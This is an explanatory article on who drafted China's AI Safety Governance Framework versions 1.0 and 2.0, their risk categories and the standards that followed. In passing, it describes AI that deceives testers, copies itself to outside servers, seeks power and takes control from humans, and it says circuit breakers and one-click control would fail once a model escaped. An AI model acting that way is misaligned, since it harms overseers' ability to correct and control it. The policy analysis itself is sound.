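# The drafters of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0

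## The institutions and experts who write the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document without the force of law. It lists the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), issues it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, guides the drafting. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and the current edition, version 3.0, on 14 September 2026.

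The framework grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of how the world should govern AI, which President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023. According to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) by CAICT, a state research institute for communications technology, Xi particularly stressed preventing risks and making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out the initiative. The introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a reprint by the European standardisation office in China, gives this purpose and a second one, consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes. The CAC again linked the framework to the initiative when it announced versions 2.0 and 3.0.

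The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) in the framework's title covers both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. TC260 chose "safety" for its own English text, while Mark (2024) chose "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's note on version 1.0. The same word appears in the committee's Chinese name, where the English has "cybersecurity". The breadth of the word affects what goes into the document. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the 安全 risks include both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. English speakers would readily call the first a safety problem, but probably not the second.

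### TC260 and the legal status of its documents

TC260 is a technical committee of the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards agency. Most of its work has little to do with AI. In August 2025 alone, SESEC reported, the committee announced an international standard led by China, the approval of seven national cybersecurity standards, public comment on two plans for families of standards, and the revision of several older standards. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) nonetheless call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

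They also describe TC260 as an organisation under the CAC. The committee formally reports to the standards agency but in practice works under the internet regulator, and its leadership has at times linked the two. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, a report from when the committee still had "Information Security" in its name, names Zhao Zeliang as its vice-chairman. Zhao was then also the CAC's chief engineer and head of its cybersecurity bureau. The other keynote speaker at the Qingdao meeting came from the market regulator's department for standards.

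The committee mainly produces national standards, which are coded GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists both kinds, including a mandatory standard for wiping data from electronic products and a recommended one for the format in which companies list the components of their software. Each standard starts as a numbered project and goes through drafting and public comment before approval. In September 2025, within ten days of releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on grading the risks of AI applications. The project was still "under drafting" the following April, according to SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026).

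The framework moves faster because it is less formal than a national standard or a CAC regulation. The CAC calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 in a notice translated in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The cover of version 3.0 has a title, the committee's name and a month, but not the GB number of a national standard. Unlike the CAC's rules on generative AI, the framework does not bind the companies that offer such services. A reader could miss this in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, because the editors list version 1.0 as "enacted", a word that better suits a statute.

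The framework can influence companies even though it is only guidance. In a state television interview about version 3.0, reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that officials can measure the companies they supervise against the framework, so companies benefit from meeting it beforehand. Wen added that customers may also trust such companies more. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would.

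### The CAC's guidance and the September releases

The notices for versions 2.0 and 3.0 both contain the phrase "under the guidance of" the CAC, but neither describes that guidance or mentions meetings, edits or a final sign-off. The CAC's visible ties to the framework are institutional. It has authority over the bodies that do the work, announces each version and publishes the full text on its website. One of its support centres also helped draft version 3.0. It is impossible to tell from this how much of the wording comes from CAC officials, though it is hard to imagine TC260 issuing a version that the CAC disliked.

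The newsletter Geopolitechs interprets the arrangement politically. In its view, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and the yearly framework updates let it keep its influence over AI policy in the meantime, with TC260 supplying the technical skill. The CAC's own explanation for the updates, which is compatible with this one, is that the technology and its risks keep changing.

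All three releases fell in China's Cybersecurity Week, an annual public-awareness campaign held in September. The CAC runs it with nine other bodies, including the Communist Party's propaganda department, the police ministry, the central bank and the national trade union federation, according to the Xinhua reporters 王 and 萧 (2026) in *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕*. TC260 presented version 3.0 at the opening ceremony in Jinan. The ceremony also featured test results for AI tools in cyber defence and a batch of home cameras registered under a new security label. The week is a regular showcase for the CAC's work, which is probably enough to explain the timing, and it also serves as a deadline. Wen described the result, three versions in three years, as governing in small, quick steps.

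Sheehan and Singer treat the venue as a clue to the intended audience. China launched version 2.0 at home a week before the 2025 United Nations General Assembly, and used the UN meetings to present a separate initiative on AI cooperation. Other evidence suggests an international audience, since TC260 publishes an official English translation with each version and the framework's stated purpose is to carry out an initiative addressed to the whole world. Sheehan and Singer weigh both and conclude that the framework is mainly meant for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They give more weight to the Chinese standards that followed version 1.0 than to the venue, and the standards are the better argument because a government can launch a diplomatic text anywhere.

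### Who drafted each version

The drafting of version 1.0 is the least documented. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the work and gathered input from across the AI community, seeking consensus so that industry would find the result practical and acceptable. It names no institute, company or person that took part. The introduction to version 1.0 mentions companies and research institutes only as groups among which TC260 hoped to build agreement, so it does not identify contributors.

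The CAC gave more detail for version 2.0. Its notice credits CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre, with organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text jointly. CNCERT/CC also comes under the CAC. The notice cites only one person from the drafting side, an unnamed CNCERT/CC official. Jiang (2025) gives the same account of the drafting in the China Daily article *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*. So the CAC guided the work, CNCERT/CC organised the drafting, and TC260 lent its name and status to the result. Shorter accounts leave out these distinctions. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* mentions only the committee, and Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, writes in a state newspaper that "the Chinese government" drafted version 2.0 with outside institutions.

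Version 2.0 also has an acknowledgements section. Sheehan and Singer say it includes the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. They name no other organisations and no individuals. Being acknowledged doesn't show what a participant did. Huawei, for example, may have written a chapter, sent two engineers to a meeting, or commented on a late draft.

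It is unclear how much the outside experts matter. Sheehan and Singer take the breadth of the coalition as a sign that the framework may become a foundation for later policy, and they think the exercise shows how the party-state studies a technology before deciding how to govern it. The newsletter Geopolitechs, writing about Chinese scholars in general, says that they debate AI governance intensely, but that the government has grown cautious and many of their discussions seem to have little influence on policy. The acknowledgements are good evidence that officials consulted a wide circle, including firms that would have to comply with any resulting standards, but they don't show whose view won when the participants disagreed.

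The publicly credited organiser changed with version 3.0. In its notice, available as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC credits TC260 itself with organising the work. It names two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and refers generally to other professional bodies, research institutes and companies. The CAC does not mention CNCERT/CC, the organiser a year earlier, or give a reason for leaving it out. CNCERT/CC may still have contributed, because the two names are followed by 等 ("among others"), which leaves the list open.

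In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 is less specific than the CAC and thanks no one by name, referring only to "relevant" institutions and companies. The document has an acknowledgements page at the end of each of its Chinese and English halves. English-language coverage again left out the details. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the new version simply to the Chinese government.

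Staff of both named bodies explained version 3.0 on state television that week, in a report carried as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Data and Technology Support Centre, discussed gaps in compliance testing. Li Yangchun, deputy director of an institute within the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described how company self-assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators should fit together. Li spoke of the assessment system that "we" have built, which could mean the drafting team, the academy or the country. The report gives both speakers' posts but does not identify either as a drafter, so the only basis for inferring that they may well have worked on the text is where they are employed.

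### Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun

The evidence supports treating two scholars often mentioned in connection with version 2.0 as commentators rather than drafters. One of them, Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a Chinese-language explainer of it. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong's view that the attention to extreme risks was among the most important changes. They present Hong as an expert interpreter, and caution that such explainers are an imperfect guide to how officials will apply the framework.

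*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 that the CAC published on its website. Its publication suggests that the regulator was content for people to interpret the framework as Wang does, but it does not make Wang an author of the framework.

Wang's employer does have a working connection with the committee. TC260's working group on AI safety held its third full meeting of 2026 at the laboratory in July, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见*, published in the Chinese news digest 每日新闻摘录 (2026). The meeting dealt with national standards and safety rules for particular industries, and took place ten months after version 2.0 came out. It places the laboratory among the institutions around TC260, but does not show that the laboratory's researchers wrote the framework.

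## Version 1.0 of September 2024 and the standards plan that followed

Version 1.0 is fewer than thirty pages long in TC260's English translation and ends with a table of 26 risks and the committee's proposed response to each. The table lists technical countermeasures, which developers and operators carry out themselves, and "comprehensive governance measures" such as regulation, research and training. Most of the preceding pages explain the table's entries.

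TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) opens with four principles. The first is to "be inclusive and prudent". The committee encourages AI development and promises timely action when national security, the public interest or individual rights are at stake. The second is agile governance, which means following the technology closely and adjusting the measures as the risks change. The third combines technical controls with management, and gives developers, service providers and users their own responsibilities. The fourth is international cooperation.

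In the list of aims above the principles, TC260 wants to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and in the next line it makes preventing risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". It does not say which aim should give way when the two conflict, perhaps because the committee wanted both regulators and industry to accept the text.

### Two categories and 26 risks

In version 1.0, TC260 divides AI risks into two categories. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as when a model presents invented facts as true. Application risks come from how people use, misuse or abuse AI, such as when a fraudster uses a model to write phishing emails. TC260 added a third category, derivative risks, in version 2.0, though some secondary accounts wrongly list three categories for version 1.0.

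| Category | Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Reasoning that nobody can trace, bias, invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Collection without consent, poisoned training data |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors, interrupted supplies of chips and software |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Threats to "ideological security", leaked business secrets |
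| Application | Real-world | 3 | Failures in self-driving cars, help with crimes or weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons", "cognitive warfare" |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination, upheaval in the social order, loss of control |

The list is broad because 安全 means both safety and security. Its "ideological security" entry covers AI output that threatens the political order, alongside false information and privacy leaks. "Cognitive warfare" includes the use of fake news and social media bots to interfere in another country's affairs. The supply chain entry covers restrictions by "certain countries" on exports of chips, software and tools. TC260 counts this as an inherent risk, although a foreign government's trade policy is not a flaw in the technology. Conversely, it counts security flaws that spread from a foundation model to the products built on it as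 an application risk, even though they start as technical defects.

Frontier risks appear mainly in two entries. In the first, on dual-use technology, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets. A separate entry covers ordinary cyberattacks, such as password cracking and malicious code. The second frontier-risk entry describes AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. TC260 lists this entry among the ethical risks, directly after changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education, and the entry's title refers to AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future".

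Chinese specialists noticed these passages. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy and research, describes four commentaries in *China Information Security*, a journal that a government cybersecurity centre oversees. A researcher at that centre drew attention to the provisions on human control, value alignment and emergency response. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In a more practical commentary, the China Electronics Standardization Institute called for standards to carry out the framework.

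### Loss of control and weapons misuse in the table

The table lists only one technical countermeasure, 4.2.4(b), for loss of control, which is risk 3.2.4(c). It calls for efficient emergency management and control measures for AI systems in key sectors, meaning government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety or health. A power company, for example, would need a way to override its AI in an emergency. The measure would probably not cover a laboratory whose unreleased model had begun copying itself to outside servers. It also helps only after something has gone wrong. The technical column includes no test for self-replication or power-seeking that a developer should run before release.

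TC260 proposes more measures against weapons misuse. Under 4.2.2(a), providers should limit their services to what users need and remove features that people might abuse. Under 4.2.2(b), they should get better at tracing the end use of their systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Under 4.1.2(c), developers should keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training material. The table lists this last measure in two of the data rows instead of the weapons row, but it serves the same purpose.

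Other rows fit poorly too, so this gap doesn't show that the drafters had carefully ranked the two dangers. For accidents caused by AI in traffic or medicine, the only technical countermeasure is tracing end use, which would do little for a misdiagnosed patient. For cyberattacks, TC260 lists a mechanism that protects the model from tampering but doesn't protect the attacker's victims. Even 4.2.4(b), the emergency measure for loss of control, is also listed as a response to upheaval in the social order. The row on loss of control may be thin because the drafters could borrow ideas for weapons from export control, where tracing end use is routine, but had no comparable field to draw on for AI that resists its operators.

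Other parts of version 1.0 are relevant to loss of control, but the table does not connect them to it. TC260 asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", methods of making a model's behaviour fit human values. It also says users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to human-based or traditional methods after an accident. The table groups the governance measure on emergency plans and drills with backdoors, computing infrastructure and supply chains, though it seems an obvious match for loss of control.

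The governance column is less specific than the technical one. It pairs measures with whole groups of risks, and all 13 application risks, including leaked business secrets and an AI seizing control, share the same five measures: graded management of AI applications, traceability of AI services, training of specialists, public education with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation.

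### Registration and the guidelines for each group

The most ambitious proposal in version 1.0 is in measure 5.1, on graded management. TC260 wants China to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, as well as those used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. The committee does not say what the threshold is, how it would be measured or which authority would keep the register. Still, a capability threshold could cover a powerful model before anyone uses it dangerously, which the emergency measure for key sectors cannot do.

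TC260 ends the main text with separate guidelines for four groups. The guidelines for developers are the most technical. Developers should test their models regularly, including in isolated environments, write detailed reports on the results, and make sure that commercial versions can be rolled back. Service providers should publish what their products can and cannot do, report safety incidents to the authorities, and reserve the right in their contracts to end the service when a customer misuses it. The guidelines for users in key sectors cover audits, backups and limits on data access. General users get everyday advice, such as choosing reputable providers, reading the terms of service and preventing children from becoming addicted.

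The guidelines do not specify how much testing a company should do or what a label should look like. TC260 left those details to standards.

### The AI Safety Standards System

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan called the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0). The public could comment from 26 January to 21 February, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). An annex matches the planned standards to the seven groups of risks in version 1.0. Work on a standards system began before the framework came out. SESEC reported at the release of version 1.0 that the committee's secretariat had described this work at an event in June 2024.

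MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the draft's five parts: foundational standards, on which the rest are based; management standards, which deal with governance; key technical standards, which deal with protecting important AI technologies; standards for testing and evaluation; and standards for the use of AI in products and industries. Because the draft is organized by type of standard and version 1.0 by risk, the annex is needed to connect them.

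Concordia AI counts 24 current and future standards in the draft. SESEC's figures for TC260's work on AI also total 24, with 16 documents published and eight in development. The published documents, none of them mandatory, were 12 recommended national standards, three implementation guidelines and one technical document, a type that TC260 may later turn into a national standard. The eight in development included one mandatory standard, presumably the one on labelling, which the national standards agency issued a month later.

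Frontier risks are more prominent in this plan than in the countermeasure table, but mostly as future work. According to Concordia AI, the draft includes approved and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. For loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents, TC260 only announced plans to develop standards. One proposal, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", would address loss of control directly, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. Concordia AI's list of the draft's frontier topics does not include weapons misuse, which receives more countermeasures than loss of control in version 1.0.

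TC260 gained a competitor in December 2024, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up its own committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. In March 2025 that committee published a draft plan that included standards on interpretability, risk classification and AI agents, to be finished within two to three years. Concordia AI regards these industry standards as subordinate to national ones, but found the ministry's plan detailed and its deadlines promising.

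### The standards finished before version 2.0

Four national standards on AI-generated content and generative AI were finished between January 2025 and the release of version 2.0 that September. The labelling standard was the only mandatory one and the only one that had taken effect by then.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Issued | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Mandatory | 28 February 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
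| GB/T 45654-2025 | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services | Voluntary | 25 April 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
| GB/T 45652-2025 | Data for pre-training and fine-tuning | Voluntary | 25 April 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
| GB/T 45674-2025 | Data annotation | Voluntary | 25 April 2025 | 1 November 2025 |

Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling rules as evidence that China was already turning the framework into binding requirements. The two are connected, since TC260 had called for "explicit and implicit labels" in version 1.0, but the chronology weakens the idea that the framework caused the standards. TC260 had published drafts of the three voluntary standards in April and May 2024, according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft labelling rules came out in September 2024, the same month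 as version 1.0, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* (2025). In these four cases, TC260 was largely fitting existing projects into a common plan. The standards it first proposed in the plan are a better test of the framework's influence, and those on loss of control were still proposals.

#### Labelling

The CAC released the labelling standard on 14 March 2025 together with its Measures for Labeling. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) explains that the two carry out labelling duties from China's earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The measures also require platforms to verify and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The foreword lists the Communist Party's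 cyberspace office, the CAC's other name, as the body that proposed the standard and is responsible for it.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out two kinds of label, including explicit labels, which are meant for people to notice. A picture must carry text stating that AI generated or synthesised it, and the text's height must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side. A video must show the label in its opening frames for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

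Implicit labels help trace a file. The company that generates the content adds a field to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The field records whether the content is definitely AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so, along with who produced it and its unique number. It also has room for the name of the platform that distributed the content and that platform's own number. A screenshot does not preserve the original metadata. A digital watermark within the image might survive, but the standard permits watermarks without requiring them.

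On 28 August, TC260 adopted a further technical guide covering metadata labels for common image formats, including JPEG, PNG and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). Enforcement of the labelling rules began on 1 September. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools.

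#### Generative AI services

The three voluntary standards cover models' training data and outputs. The main one is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It requires providers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and commercial misconduct. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration with the authorities. This criterion of public influence differs from the capability threshold that TC260 had proposed in version 1.0.

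Unlike version 1.0, this standard names its drafters. It lists about 40 organisations, starting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC and including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. It also lists more than 80 individuals, including a Wang Yingchun, who is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory scholar. If so, the scholar helped draft a TC260 standard, though not necessarily the framework.

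Two narrower standards accompany it. The *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) helps providers filter training data for the same 31 risks. The *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the people who label training examples and the procedures they follow. Its final version requires providers to fine-tune on at least 200 examples for each risk, but the required share of safety-related examples fell from 30 percent in the draft to 3 percent, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025).

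The standards are voluntary in name, but Concordia AI calls them de facto requirements because providers have to submit documents such as keyword lists and evaluation data when they register. CSET is less sure that companies will follow them while rushing to release new models. In December 2025, eight months after the standards were issued, CSET had still not found a public full text of the final standards on training data and annotation.

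The finished standards leave out most of the frontier risks. An early technical document behind the basic requirements mentioned deception, self-replication, and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to Concordia AI, the drafters removed that reference from the draft national standard and did not restore it in the final version, although TC260 had by then included self-replication and these weapons in version 1.0.

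## Version 2.0 of September 2025: what changed, and the standards drawn from it

Version 2.0 lasted a year, until version 3.0 replaced it in September 2026. In the preface to version 2.0, the drafters say they revised version 1.0 so soon because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", as Jiang quotes them. They point to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small, efficient open-source models, which made AI much easier to deploy.

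Version 2.0 kept the original order of principles, risks, countermeasures and safety guidelines. SESEC considers the main changes to be the finer classification of risks and the new method of grading them. The drafters also added a principle and an appendix on keeping AI under human control, and rearranged the safety guidelines.

### Derivative risks

The new third category, derivative risks, covers harm that wide use of AI can do to society and the environment, even when it works as intended. The drafters expect capital, technology and data to matter more in the economy while labour loses value and demand for "traditional labor" falls markedly. They criticise the "disorderly construction" of computing infrastructure for its use of electricity, land and water. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning that relying on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". The ethical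 risks include stronger social bias, easier access to sensitive biological information, and users becoming emotionally dependent on human-like AI products.

Some of this material was already in version 1.0, under a different heading. There, TC260 mentioned changing views on employment, fertility and education among the ethical risks of applications. Sheehan and Singer rightly call the new passage on labour a marked improvement on that vague sentence, but the sentence remains, almost unchanged, in the passages of version 2.0 that Jiang translates. Loss of control also moved. Jiang and Geopolitechs both present it as a derivative risk, which is an odd classification, since a system that copies itself to outside servers is hardly a side effect of wide use.

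### Guidelines for each stage of the life cycle

Version 2.0 lists its safety guidelines by stage (research and development, deployment, operation, and use) instead of by group of actors. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures. Developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, whoever deploys it should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs and watermark the output. Jiang adds a measure for governments and courts, which should use deepfake detection when they publish information or collect evidence.

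Not all of these measures are new. Version 1.0 already included rollback in its guidelines for developers. The new arrangement is still useful for a company that fine-tunes an open-source model, hosts it and uses it in its own offices, because under version 1.0 it had to piece its duties together from several lists.

The list of policy measures also grew to include a national system for assessing AI safety, shared risk databases and channels for public complaints. Version 1.0 already called for international cooperation through the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS.

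### How much of the frontier-risk material is new

The drafters gave frontier risks more prominence and explanation in version 2.0, but the two main dangers were already in version 1.0. China Briefing, a business news site, mistakenly says that version 2.0 added loss of control to TC260's list of risks.

| Subject | In version 1.0 | Added in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons: the risk | Non-experts need less skill to make and use them | How the knowledge gets into AI systems, and who might want it |
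| Weapons: countermeasures | Sensitive data kept out of training, end use traced, services limited | The exclusion of training data repeated, with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data named |
| Loss of control: the risk | Self-replication, self-awareness, power-seeking | The possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Loss of control: countermeasures | Emergency management in key sectors | "Circuit breakers" and "one-click control" |
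| Loss of control: status | One entry among the ethical risks | A governance principle and the first item in an appendix |
| Open-source models | Flaws that spread from a foundation model | Criminals who train malicious models |

The drafters now describe how extremists or terrorists could use AI to get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge of these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents in a database or on the web and passes them to the model before it answers. The drafters warn that if extremists or terrorists get weapons knowledge this way, they could undermine the existing system of arms control.

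Excluding weapons research from training data, the old countermeasure, looks incomplete when a system can retrieve documents. Even if a developer removed every weapons paper from the training data, the finished system might still fetch one when a user asked for it. Exclusion is only one of the measures proposed against weapons misuse, but addressing the new warning requires a different one, such as a filter on what a system may retrieve and pass on.

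The countermeasures for loss of control are more concrete than those in version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer quote "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", intended for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically once it crossed a set limit, and one-click control would let a person take over at once. An inspector can check whether a company has built either mechanism much more easily than whether it has met a general request for "emergency management". But both mechanisms require the operator to still have access to the system, so, like the emergency measure in version 1.0, they would be of little help once a model had copied itself elsewhere.

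The new principle calls for trustworthy applications and the prevention of loss of control. None of the four principles in version 1.0 mentioned the subject. A supporting appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", first calls for a system of human control at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It also asks for value alignment, which TC260 had already requested from developers in 2024. How much the rule on final decisions would achieve depends on which stages count as critical. For example, a clerk who approves each payment by an AI agent has more control over the payments than one who approves only the agent's plan in the morning.

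#### Open-source models

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The drafters were concerned that a defect in such a model could spread to every product built on it, a concern they had already raised in version 1.0 about foundation models in general. They also expected open-source foundation models to make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models,'" a concern that was new in version 2.0.

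The proposed countermeasure is to better assess how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it seems to address only the older risk of inherited flaws. Assessments further down the chain would not stop a criminal from deliberately removing a model's safeguards. A circuit breaker would not either, because the criminal runs the downloaded copy and can leave the breaker out. Stronger measures would probably have to come before release, when a developer can still withhold the weights, and that would conflict with the government's general support for open-source AI.

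### How risk grading works

In version 1.0, TC260 only raised the idea of grading AI systems. In version 2.0, the drafters set out three factors for grading systems and five levels. The factors are the system's level of intelligence, the nature of the application and how widely people use it. SESEC translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Stricter measures are meant to apply at the higher levels.

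TC260's later draft guide to the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), sets out the order of work most clearly. While planning an application, an organisation first identifies its inherent, application and derivative risks, using version 2.0 as a reference. It then assigns one of the five risk levels by considering the setting, the level of intelligence and similar factors together. Next it assesses the "capability maturity" of each company that will build or run the system, which is how well the company can manage AI safety. Each company's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk level. If it is lower, the company must improve or the organisation must replace it.

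Suppose a supplier offers hospitals an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency (this example is not from TC260). The risks include invented symptoms, leaked medical records and nurses who lose the habit of judging for themselves. The nature of the application raises the risk level, because a wrong ranking could kill someone. The system's level of intelligence matters less if it only suggests an order for a nurse to confirm than if it assigns beds by itself. A trial in one hospital is small in scale compared with use across a whole province. The trial with a nurse might be rated a considerable risk, and the automatic system across the province a major one. Every company involved in the province-wide system would then need a maturity level at least as high as its risk level.

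Those two results are guesses, because the scheme leaves many details undecided. Sheehan and Singer find it "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters ask each sector's regulators to adopt it and adapt it to their field. In the hospital example, the health authorities would have to decide how many hospitals count as large scale, how much a nurse's confirmation lowers the level, and what a supplier must do at each level.

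The scheme is less suited to frontier risks, since it grades uses of AI. A powerful model that a laboratory is still testing has no application or users yet, so there is little to measure for two of the three factors. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would cover such a model, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and commit in advance to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. They want Chinese regulators to make such policies mandatory for frontier developers.

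### The standards that followed

TC260 worked on several related documents in the year after version 2.0. Some apply it directly, while others were already under way or responded to other events.

| Document | Type | Latest known status | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response for generative AI services | Practice guide | Issued 22 September 2025 | AI-driven cyberattacks, briefly |
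| General principles for the safe use of AI | Practice guide | Draft, January 2026 | Human takeover and emergency shutdown |
| Ethics and safety guidelines | Practice guide | Released May 2026 | Human control at key stages |
| Classification and grading of AI applications | National standard | Draft for public comment, 15 July 2026 | Indirectly, through its list of risks |
| Basic requirements for AI agents | Mandatory national standard | Proposed, spring 2026 | Shutdown and human intervention |
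| Human-like AI services | Mandatory national standard | In revision, approval expected April 2027 | None specified |

#### The grading standard

The standard on classification and grading is the most closely connected to version 2.0. TC260 called for drafters ten days after the release and published the draft for comment on 15 July 2026. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give the deadline as 13 September 2027, and China Briefing reads the 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of comments from industry. The year looks like a mistake for 2026, because 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication. That date is also one day before the release of version 3.0. Even with the earlier deadline, a final text in 2026 would have been unusually fast, because TC260's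 three voluntary standards on generative AI took about a year from draft to issue.

The draft changes the method somewhat. It classifies an application by its setting, its intelligence and its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. Scale is no longer one of the three dimensions, although it could still affect how severe a harm would be. The organisation then grades the application by the probability and severity of its risks. The five levels remain, and the highest level given to any risk becomes the overall level. If the hospital system posed a considerable risk to patients' data and a major risk to their lives, its overall level would be major.

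An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition together with derivative risks, and ethics. These could cover weapons misuse or loss of control, but the method still starts from an application. Such standards are usually voluntary, but China Briefing expects regulators to use this one as a benchmark and thinks state-owned companies may require it in tenders before any law does.

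#### The emergency response guide

TC260 issued its emergency response guide one week after version 2.0. It had published a draft of the guide in December 2024, so the guide is better seen as a parallel project than a product of version 2.0. Zhang and colleagues connect the guide with a wider change in Chinese policy. In February 2025, the government put AI safety incidents in its national emergency plan, on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.

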